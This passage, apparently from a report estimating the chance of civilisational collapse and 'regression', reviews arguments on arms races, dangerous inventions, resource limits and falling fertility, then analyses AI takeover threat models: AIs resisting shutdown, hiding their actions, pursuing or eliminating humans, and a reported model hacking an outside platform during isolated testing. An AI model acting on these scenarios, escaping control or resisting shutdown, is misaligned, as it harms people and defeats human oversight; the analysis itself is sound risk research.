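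The headline of Ed Simon's New York Times review of Kemp's book put the chance of apocalypse at one in three. That doesn't fit Kemp's forecast on the podcast, where he described three possible futures: self-termination, a "Silicon Goliath" in which rulers use mass surveillance to control everyone, and a democratic transformation, which he considered the least likely. If self-termination had a one-in-three chance and transformation had less, the Silicon Goliath would have more than one in three and would be the most likely future. The figure may refer to a shorter period or a different outcome, but the headline doesn't specify either, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of the chance of regression.

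Kemp uses "default" in two senses. He thinks self-termination is the most likely long-run future, and also what will happen if nobody acts. The second claim has better support. In passages from his epilogue reprinted in *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), he calls the apparent inevitability of collapse an illusion and most of the underlying problems entirely solvable. In the nearer future he expects mass surveillance states, which he told the podcast are "close to the default condition". Such a Silicon Goliath would be oppressive, but it would have too much industry and government to count as regression.

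A global version of what Kemp calls societal collapse would come close to regression, because government, economy and population would all fail together for a long time. He doesn't estimate how many people would survive or how long they would go without industry, so his argument suggests that regression is possible but not how likely it is.

### Dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls its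 "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems that require them all to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made such a weapon from common materials. If one in a million of the world's six billion adults wanted to use one, that would be 6,000 people. If the police stopped 99% of them, 60 would still succeed. Other black balls could cause catastrophe without malicious users. A new weapon might give each of two governments a strong reason to strike first, the slight damage from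 each use of a profitable technology might add up across millions of users, or an experiment might go disastrously wrong.

Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, can be much milder than regression. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half for over a decade. Losing 15% of eight billion people would leave 6.8 billion, nearly seven times the maximum population for regression. Halving today's output would return the world economy to roughly its size in 2000, when there were already cars, power grids and computers. An event can also meet the economic test without causing the mass deaths needed to count as a catastrophe in the chain of probabilities.

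"Default" in Bostrom's phrase describes how the world is governed now. The conclusion concerns what would happen if that never changed, so there "default" means an outcome that nobody acts to prevent. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The best reply is that we don't know whether the urn contains a black ball, and we can infer little about new kinds of invention from a long run of harmless draws. People also invent defences, such as vaccines and radiation detectors, and they can control a particular danger without policing everything. Governments already track enriched uranium, for example, and most have joined a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Bostrom considers much stronger measures, including surveillance of nearly everyone, in case a black ball makes them necessary. Kemp warns about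 such measures in describing the Silicon Goliath.

Some black balls could cause damage far beyond the 15% threshold. But many dangerous technologies need laboratories, electricity or precise equipment, so they would become harder to use as industry failed. Survivors might rebuild, rediscover the weapon and suffer another disaster. That would be closer to recurrent collapse than to a century of regression, but the hypothesis doesn't imply either outcome.

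### The limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, used a computer model called World3 to explore how long economic growth could last on a finite planet. World3 links population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", industry grows and uses up the most accessible resources. Extracting the rest takes ever more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output then falls, farms lose fertiliser and machinery, and deaths rise as food and medical care run short. Because people respond to these problems only after a delay, the economy overshoots its limits before it declines.

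More recent studies have compared the model with historical data. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that two of four scenarios fitted the data best. One starts with twice as many resources as the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The two had barely diverged by 2020, so the data could not show which path the world was on. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical record more closely. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later, but the model still projected overshoot and the start of a collapse within the coming decade or so.

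A good fit during growth is weak evidence about what comes afterward, because many models can reproduce fifty years of rising output and population yet make different projections for the next fifty. Nebel and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from World3's curves after the peak, because the model keeps social and economic relationships fixed when a collapse would change them. Economists such as William Nordhaus have long objected that the model underestimates how far rising prices encourage people to find substitutes and new technology. This objection is stronger for metals, which people can recycle or replace, than for a stable climate or fertile soil.

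The collapse in World3 is also much less severe than regression. The standard run still has billions of people alive in 2100, and the model contains no governments or wars, so it cannot show whether political order would survive. Its "default" is what happens if people continue as before. In the scenarios where they limit births, pollution and consumption early enough, the world stabilizes.

The physicist Tom Murphy defines collapse more strongly, as a drastic and probably chaotic fall in energy and resource use per person that would leave people living primitively by today's standards. He thinks in millennia and would regard a collapse within the next 1,000 years as a failure. His first premise is that growth can't continue. If energy use rose by 2% a year, it would reach about 2,750 times today's level in 400 years, and the waste heat alone would make the planet dangerously hot. His second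 premise is that even constant use would exhaust resources we can't replace. His third is that competing countries and consumers will not give up enough to stop this.

He offers an "energy trap" as one reason a late change might fail. Suppose fossil fuels provide 100 units of energy a year, that this falls by two units every year, and that building replacements takes as much energy as they produce in their first 18 months. Replacing the two units lost each year would then take three units, leaving people 95 for everything else. If they built nothing, they would have 98 units in the first year, 96 in the second and 94 in the third. A politician facing an election might well prefer to build nothing, even though people would be worse off by the third year. If the replacements took four years to repay their energy, the builders would be worse off until the fifth year.

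The example shows that the trap is real but that its length depends heavily on the technology. Murphy also argues that replacing current energy use with wind and solar power would take over 100 years at a recent rate of installation. His calculation holds that rate constant, but yearly solar installations more than tripled between 2021 and 2024. Some of his evidence on depletion also looks too pessimistic. He says half of forests and wild places have been lost in sixty years, whereas the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recorded a net loss of only about 4% of forest area between 1990 and 2020. Wild habitat can disappear faster than forest, but the gap between the two figures is large.

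Murphy says he wants to be wrong. He takes collapse as his default partly out of caution, so that people will treat the risk as real and prevent it. Caution is a sensible reason to prepare for collapse even if it is unlikely, but it isn't evidence about how likely collapse is.

The collapse he describes could meet the definition of regression, since he expects chaos and thinks the population might plummet. The weakest part of the case is the step from limited resources to that outcome. Growth has to end at some point, but a society could then settle at a lower level of consumption, or shrink over several generations with its governments intact.

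### Falling birth rates

The economist Robin Hanson used to expect a rapidly growing and closely connected world economy. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he says his "default vision" is now a decline lasting several centuries, with a pause in innovation that starts in about forty years.

Hanson begins with low birth rates across most of the world, which will soon cause the population to fall. He expects the economy to shrink as a result, bringing innovation to a halt. He doubts that the people who shape world culture will raise fertility enough. Governments could borrow to pay parents large sums, but he fears elites would reject the effects on gender equality, late marriage, long schooling and intensive parenting. Meanwhile, insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, would keep growing. Resisting new technology would put them at little disadvantage if hardly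 anyone was inventing any. Hanson concludes that they would eventually replace today's dominant culture, much as Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

Hanson's claim is about the most likely future. He allows for a small chance that elites will fix fertility, or that people will greatly extend their lives or develop human-level AI before the pause.

To see how fast the population could fall, suppose women everywhere have an average of 1.4 children. About 2.1 are needed to keep a population stable, so each generation is 1.4 ÷ 2.1, or two-thirds, the size of the last. Once the age structure has settled, the whole population also shrinks by a third per generation.

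| Generations after the peak | Years, at 29 per generation | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 29 | 6.7 billion |
| 2 | 58 | 4.4 billion |
| 3 | 87 | 3.0 billion |
| 4 | 116 | 2.0 billion |
| 5 | 145 | 1.3 billion |
| 6 | 174 | 0.9 billion |

A tenfold fall takes ln 10 ÷ ln 1.5 generations, or about 5.7, which is 165 years. The real fall would start more slowly, because a population that has recently grown contains many people young enough to have children.

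The model in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) gives a similar result. It assumes that the world's fertility rate falls to 1.5 by 2100 and eventually to 1.35, at which level the population shrinks tenfold about every 151 years and reaches ten million in 2549. Working backwards at the same rate puts the population at one billion in about 2247, though the paper gives 2300. The worked example reaches one billion in 2249 if the decline starts in 2084, when the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion.

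The peak may come earlier. In 2015 the UN expected 11.2 billion people in 2100 and growth after that, but it has since lowered its forecasts repeatedly. Dougan prefers a forecast published in The Lancet, in which the population peaks at 9.73 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.79 billion by 2100.

Dougan goes further than Hanson and calls extinction the only plausible outcome. He considers continued growth extremely unlikely, sees no clear reason for fertility to settle at replacement level, and finds no evidence that it would rise again if living standards fell. In his main model, the population drops below 10,000 shortly after the year 3000. If fertility fell to 0.6 everywhere, the population would drop below that level by 2434.

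The model's result depends on almost nobody having large families for a thousand years. The US fertility rate rose from a little over two in the 1930s to more than 3.5 in the late 1950s, contrary to Dougan's claim that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling fertility trend. More importantly, the objection that low fertility corrects itself applies here as it did to survivors of a catastrophe, since even a small group with large families could raise the average over a thousand years.

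Alexander (2022), in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, rejects the claim about extinction outright and projects the growth of the Amish, who have about seven children per family and double their numbers every twenty years. If this continued, the United States would have about 450 million Amish by 2250, along with 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million other people. Such growth might well slow, because living apart from the rest of society becomes harder as a group gets larger. But it doesn't have to continue at that rate to prevent extinction.

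The growth of high-fertility groups could also keep the world above the population limit for regression. Suppose that 2.5 million people, roughly the number of Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews today, double every twenty years while ten billion others decline as in the table. The total would bottom out at about 1.7 billion after some 150 years. If the fertile groups doubled only every thirty years, the total would fall to about 0.85 billion but would stay below one billion for only about 65 years. Hanson's own mechanism for replacing today's culture therefore makes it hard for low fertility alone to cause a century-long regression.

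### A smaller economy with working factories

Alexander's other replies are about how bad the decline would be before then. In the projections he uses, Germany's population falls from 80 million to 70 million by 2100, and Brazil's from 210 million to 190 million. China's falls much further, from 1.4 billion to 800 million, but it was only about 500 million in the early twentieth century. Populations would be older, and he expects people to retire later and workers to become scarcer and better paid.

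His projections are now dated. He expected the world's population to keep rising for about eighty years and to take centuries to fall below its present level. In the projection published in The Lancet, it would probably fall below that level early in the twenty-second century. That weakens his claim about timing, though the population in 2100 would still be 8.8 billion, which is more than today.

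Alexander points out that the world of 1820 to 1920 produced railways, electricity, cars and aeroplanes with only 10–20% of today's population. He accepts that discoveries have become harder to make since then, and roughly estimates that without more researchers, science would slow to a tenth of its speed each century. He thinks it would hardly matter if a 30% smaller population reduced the rate further, from 10% of today's level to 7%.

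This is a good reply to the claim that population decline would cause the slowdown, but a poor one to the prediction that a slowdown is coming. By Alexander's own figures, innovation would nearly stop even if the population stayed stable. He is relaxed about this mainly because he expects AI or genetic engineering to transform the world before 2100. Without either, his estimate is close to Hanson's prediction.

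A halt in innovation would not shut down existing factories. Engineers can maintain a power station or build another to an old design without inventing anything. One objection to Hanson is that supply chains change constantly, so a society would need to keep innovating just to continue production, and the people who could do that would also make improvements. If so, a long stagnation with working industry is less likely than either continued progress or a faster breakdown. But repairs and substitutions could take up all of the engineers' effort, leaving production no higher than before.

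A smaller economy would not necessarily make people poorer. In the worked example, about 2.5 billion people would be alive a century after the decline began, the same number as in 1950. If output fell at the same rate as the population, they would be as rich on average as people are now. An ageing population would probably make them somewhat poorer, and shrinking towns would struggle to pay for pipes and roads built for more people. Japan's population is already falling, and the country has kept its industry and government.

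Even one billion people could run an industrial economy. The world had only about 1.6 billion people in 1900, and most of them lived in places with little industry. If the Amish or similar groups came to dominate, they might choose to use less machinery, but their communities are orderly and they trade with their neighbours. Such a world might reject many of the values that Hanson wants to preserve, but that would not make it lawless.

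### Which arguments reach regression

The table compares each argument with the conditions for regression, all of which must last for a century.

| Argument | Fewer than one billion people | Industry lost worldwide | Lasting states mostly gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp on arms races | Possible, with no estimate | Likely in a global collapse | Yes, by his definition of collapse |
| Bostrom on dangerous inventions | Not required | Not required | Not required |
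| *The Limits to Growth*, standard run | No, at least by 2100 | Output falls steeply | Not modelled |
| Murphy on resources | Possible, with no estimate | Largely | Possible, since he expects chaos |
| Hanson on fertility | Perhaps for some decades | Not necessarily | No |
| Dougan on fertility | Yes, from the 2240s or later | Not until numbers are very low | No |

Kemp and Murphy describe something like regression, but neither gives a probability for it. The fertility arguments, which have the clearest arithmetic, imply a smaller world that could keep its factories and governments for centuries.

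The chain of probabilities leaves out slow declines, but low fertility alone should add almost nothing to the chance of a regression that begins before 2100. Even if the population peaked at ten billion in 2064 and immediately began to shrink at the rate in the worked example, it would not fall below one billion until about 2229. A decline caused by exhausted resources could be faster, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. But if it led to war or widespread famine, it would probably pass the threshold for a catastrophe at some point, and the chain would already count it.

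## How AI changes the comparison

Most of the causes considered so far do their damage and then stop. A nuclear war ends when the missiles are gone or nobody is left to give orders, and an epidemic fades as it runs out of people to infect. A fishing village that survives the first few years is probably past the greatest danger. An AI system that could plan and act without supervision might be different, because it could keep acting against survivors for as long as it kept running.

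A hostile AI is more likely to kill all survivors the longer it keeps searching for them. Suppose there are 80 separate groups of survivors, and the AI has a 5% chance each year of finding and destroying any given group. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all 80 have been destroyed is effectively zero after ten years, about 0.2% after fifty, and 62% after a century. Survivors would have better odds if they started new settlements, which this calculation leaves out.

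An AI could become dangerous without hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system pursuing some other objective might achieve it more easily with more resources, or if nobody could switch it off. They treat this as a possibility that depends on the system and its safeguards, and give no probability for it. A system acting on its own would also need access to things that matter in the physical world and a way to keep running when people tried to stop it.

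### Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about what would happen to people afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would go extinct if anyone used methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. Their first premise is that developers shape an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than by writing its goals line by line. The goals that result may lead to quite different behaviour once the AI has new options. Their second premise is that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, even though we can't predict how, just as a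 beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves.

The last step is that more energy and material would help with almost any goal, so the AI would keep building power plants and factories until the Earth was too hot or too damaged for people to live on. The AI would also have a reason to remove humans early, because they might build a rival AI. In an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists behind.

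Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts part of this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees that if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, and expects that, on average, about half the people alive at the time would die.

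Greenblatt's main reason is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach in space, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. Training might produce such a preference. An AI might also expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing people.

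Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that AIs would have at least this slight motivation and, if they do, 20% likely that it would not be enough. For example, several AIs might be racing to expand and fail to agree on slowing down. The chance that a slight motivation exists and saves people is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. Some AIs might have a stronger motivation or no wish to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

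| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Share of people killed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 30% |
| AI goals that involve killing people | 4% | No figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three chances of extinction are independent, they combine to 22%, slightly below his total. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also defines death broadly, to include changing people's minds so drastically, without their consent, that they are no longer the same people.

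One reader agreed with the structure of the argument but gave AIs only a 10–15% chance of caring about people even slightly. The reader argued that if training had gone well enough for an AI to value humans as they are, it probably would not have taken over, while training that went only partly right might produce an AI satisfied with crude simulations of people praising its work. With 10–15% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motivation saves people falls from 68% to 8–12%, and extinction becomes the likely result of a takeover. Most of the gap between Greenblatt's 25% and near-certainty comes from different guesses about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, because nobody has observed the goals of a superintelligence.

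The people who survived an AI takeover would probably not live in a regressed world. They would have no government of their own, but they would share the planet with more industry than exists now. Greenblatt's figures imply that in the 75% of cases where humanity survives, about 35% of people die on average, which would leave 5.2 billion of today's 8 billion. Some of these cases could have very few survivors. He points out that an AI might ruin the biosphere while keeping some people alive in a shelter.

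Sienicki and Sienicki have a separate category for permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, even if they stay alive and prosperous. It could also happen gradually and without a disaster, as people hand over more and more decisions to machines.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is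 conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong.

RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland. The researchers could not rule out extinction from an engineered disease, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need another way to reach them. Warming from carbon dioxide alone would leave habitable places near the poles, but people can manufacture other gases that trap far more heat, and enough of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this a true extinction threat but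 found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

Vermeer thinks an AI would need all four of the following to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

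The study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult with tools people already understand, but it provides little evidence about tools that a more capable AI might invent. Its hypothesis was also easy to defend, because a threat can be serious without being conclusive. The study examined the three methods mainly one at a time, although it acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them.

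RAND's researchers believe that none of their scenarios could kill everyone by accident, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as a side effect. The two claims are about different kinds of AI. RAND's hypothetical AI has to work through weapons and factories that people built and mostly still run, while the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book has its own industry, which keeps growing until it changes the whole planet.

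The same difference affects an argument from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar reports that some participants thought an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places, and that it might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Other participants replied that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its machines. AIs might also fight one another and harm humans in the process.

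Remoteness protects people if an AI has to find them and send something to kill them, but not if the oceans boil. So the tournament argument is most convincing for AIs that are dangerous but limited. Greenblatt thinks those AIs might have more reason to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because they couldn't otherwise be confident of winning. These AIs are the most likely to kill billions while leaving survivors.

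### AI as a cause of collapse without extinction

People who worry about AI often give a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that it leads to disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Several of the ways AI could cause a collapse don't involve a takeover.

One risk is deliberate misuse. A small group might use AI to help make a pathogen, or to attack power and water systems, without the expertise such attacks once required. This is close to Bostrom's fear of a technology that lets a few people cause mass destruction. AI systems can already break into computers without anyone intending it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that OpenAI was testing one of its models in an isolated environment when the model hacked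 Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks.

Ending industry worldwide would be much harder than breaking into one company. Power stations use many kinds of equipment, and engineers can restart most stations by hand after a purely digital attack. To keep the power off worldwide for years, an attack would have to destroy machines that are slow to replace, such as large transformers, in nearly every country. A pathogen could kill far more people, but it would leave the equipment intact.

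AI could also cause a collapse through mistakes in systems that run essential services. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, cited in a RAND paper, almost a quarter of companies already using AI reported at least moderate use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Governments are adopting AI for work ranging from administration to defence.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on the same models may fail together. Suppose ten electricity grids each have a 1% chance of a disastrous control error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model and the error comes from a flaw in it, the chance is 1%. Most such failures would be brief, since operators could switch the model off. Recovery would take longer if the staff who ran the grids without the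 model had retired and nobody had trained replacements.

War is probably the most dangerous of these causes. An overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes several ways AI might lead to war. An AI monitoring system might provoke a nuclear exchange, AI might design new weapons that favour whoever strikes first, and automated command might leave leaders less time to think. Governments might also see the competition to build advanced AI as winner-takes-all, and one that expected to lose might attack while it still could.

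Warning systems have made dangerous mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An AI might have judged as well as Petrov did, or better, but it might instead have reported the attack with great confidence to leaders who had learned to trust it.

If AI started a nuclear war, people would die from the bombs and the failed harvests, so the chance that anyone survived would be much the same as in any other nuclear war of that size. Such a war belongs with the disasters that almost always leave survivors, even though forecasters may count it as an AI catastrophe.

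The remaining cause is a failed takeover. Greenblatt notes that unsuccessful attempts could kill many people, for instance through a pandemic. He thinks this is more likely if there are many different rogue AIs, because there is a greater chance that one of them could gain from mass death. People might defeat all of them and still be left with a ruined economy.

### Whether AI could outlast the industry that runs it

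An AI takeover could lead to a disordered human world only if the AI stopped working or left people alone. AI systems run in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. RAND's researchers considered an AI that spread a pathogen with drones. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, they concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

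Solar panels or a dam might keep some computers running for longer, but the machines would still wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody could make more, half would be gone in less than seven years, and only 0.5% would still work after fifty. Making new ones would be extremely hard. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it uses parts from hundreds of suppliers. To replace this supply chain, an AI would need robots that could mine, refine, build and repair almost anything.

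An AI that attacked before it had such robots would probably shut down along with the economy it had destroyed, though it might pursue survivors for a few years first. At the 5% yearly loss rate used earlier, about 48 of the 80 groups would remain after ten years. They would live without industry, probably without states, and with no AI left to rule them. RAND's researchers warn that such survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

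A capable AI would presumably foresee this and wait until it no longer needed people. If its takeover then succeeded, industry would keep running, so the world would not meet the definition of regression. A takeover that led to regression would most likely involve a mistake, such as the AI overestimating what its robots could do. It might also involve an AI whose goals didn't depend on its own survival, perhaps because a person had told it to cause as much destruction as possible.

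In an intermediate case, AIs would keep a small industrial territory running and ignore the humans scattered outside it. This could count as regression if the territory were small enough, because industry would have failed across nearly all of the world. But the territory seems unlikely to stay small for a century. An AI that could build everything it needed in one region could probably do so in others.

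Survivors who rebuilt industry might face the same danger again, because copies of the AI could remain on storage devices, alongside textbooks explaining how to run it.

### AI as a remedy

The abilities that make AI dangerous could also prevent disasters. Hadshar reports that some of the tournament's participants argued that AI might improve security as well as weaken it, and that AI systems might help make other AI systems safe. An attacker can use a program that finds flaws in software, but the software's owner can use it first and fix the flaws. AI could also detect an unusual cluster of illnesses early or suggest designs for a vaccine.

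An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would save very little time unless it also shortened trials and manufacturing. In the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna's scientists designed their vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators first approved it only in December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. Several of the best precautions don't need AI. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting gases that trap a lot of heat and improving surveillance for pandemics.

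After a catastrophe, AI could make surviving knowledge easier to use. A library may hold the right book on soap or bearings, but somebody has to find it and work out how to apply it to the materials at hand. Some AI models run on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. A model of eight billion numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up about four gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. In fair weather, a single 100-watt solar panel might collect enough energy to run it on a 50-watt laptop for six hours a day.

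Such a model could translate a manual or guide someone through setting a broken bone. But small models make many factual mistakes, and a confident wrong answer about which wild plants are safe to eat could kill people. Laptops also don't last as long as paper. If a tenth of the working laptops failed each year, 12% would still work after twenty years. Some would therefore last through the decades when recovery is most likely, and survivors could copy out the most useful answers by hand before the last machines failed.

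AI might also replace some of the workers and researchers a catastrophe had killed. This would help most if an industrial region survived. Engineers in Australia, for example, would have to learn to make hundreds of parts they now import, and AI could help a small team do the work of a much larger one. But AI could not dig ore or cast metal without robots, and Australia would need imported chips to replace its computers when they wore out.

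The best evidence that AI can take over research comes from AI development itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI could speed up other sciences as much, the long pause in innovation that Hanson expects from falling birth rates might never happen. But Anthropic has enormous data centres and a reliable supply of electricity, which a world that had lost its industry would lack.

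### Whether a future without AI would be worse

The case for AI as a remedy is strongest if the world is in serious trouble without it. In a 2023 essay about pausing AI, Scott Alexander argued that a future without AI would probably be short and grim. He thought the most likely ending was a catastrophe caused by synthetic biology. If people avoided that, he expected stagnation, increasingly oppressive governments and falling birth rates to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions.

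He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance that within a hundred years humanity would be dead or heading for a decline like Venezuela's. But he also thought short, well-designed pauses might make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers, so he didn't conclude that developers should go as fast as possible.

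Alexander's 50% combines extinction with a decline like Venezuela's and doesn't give the share of each, so it can't be used as an estimate of regression. Venezuela has suffered a terrible economic decline, and millions of people have left, but it still has a government, power stations and an oil industry. The 50% is also much higher than forecasters' estimates of about 5–7% by 2100 for catastrophes without AI, although those cover a shorter period and leave out slow decline.

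Comparing the 50% directly with the 20% is also misleading, because a badly governed and stagnant world may improve, while a destroyed one cannot recover. AI could also increase the danger from bioweapons, which Alexander fears most, so building it might make the problem worse before it helped to solve it.

Alexander's argument is a good reason not to give up AI forever, but it is a weak reason to hurry, because his numbers can support a pause. If a 50% risk were spread evenly over a century, a ten-year pause would carry a risk of about 6.7%. Counting every bad outcome equally, the pause would be worth that risk if it reduced the danger from AI from 20% to below about 14%. The risk during the pause would probably be lower than 6.7%, because Alexander expected most of the other problems to take a few generations to become critical.

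### How views have moved since 2022

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that he agreed about the danger. Maxwell reports that Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

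In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That averages about 0.04% a year, while Hubinger's figure averages at least 1% a year. If AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% figure and Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would have to believe that a takeover within the decade was about 40% likely or more.

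Hubinger's statement is weak evidence of how far opinion has moved, because he is one person and may have been just as worried in 2022. His view is also far from the typical expert's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a much milder event than extinction.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project are a better measure of change because the same people have published them repeatedly. One of the group's milestones is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, in three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he saw a 50% chance of reaching this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

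The next large change came in November. Kokotajlo, then the most bullish member of the group, had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report. Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

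Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics.

These are mostly forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they don't directly estimate how many people it would kill. But superforecasters in 2022 gave higher estimates of extinction risk when they assumed advanced AI would arrive by 2070, and the new dates are more than forty years before that.

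Earlier dates also affect what kind of disaster is likely. If AI becomes superhuman at research before anyone has built robots that can maintain an economy, there will be a period in which it is very capable but still depends on people. An attack during that period could end in regression. But the period may be short, because such an AI could speed up work on robots.

### The effect on each factor

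AI could change every factor in the chain of probabilities, and most of them could move in either direction.

| Factor | How AI could raise it | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (*C*) | Misuse, war over AI, attempted takeovers | Earlier warnings and better defences |
| Worldwide loss of industry (*L*) | Attacks on infrastructure, flaws shared by many systems | Faster repairs, or an AI that keeps industry running for itself |
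| Survival of some people (*S*) | Practical advice on food, water and disease | Pursuit of survivors, or damage to the whole planet |
| Population below one billion for a century | More deaths at the start | Help with farming without industry |
| Lasting disorder (*D*) | Governments that can't function without AI | Help for the officials who remain |
| No recovery within a century (*N*) | Skills lost because machines had taken over the work, fear of technology | Portable knowledge and less need for specialists |

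For regression, AI probably affects *C* the most. Even the superforecasters of 2022 thought AI added substantially to the risk of a catastrophe, and earlier dates for advanced AI make that addition larger. AI's effect on *L* is less clear, because misuse and war could destroy industry, while a successful AI takeover would preserve it. How much AI helped recovery would depend on how many computers still worked, so it should reduce *N* most if the collapse is recent or incomplete.

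The formula for extinction also has a term for cases in which everyone dies without first losing industry. That term is very small for the other causes, but it may be the main one for AI. An AI with its own factories and robots could kill everyone while industry kept growing. In that case, evidence that farmers and islanders could live without electricity would be almost irrelevant to whether they would survive.

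## Combining the estimates in a worked example

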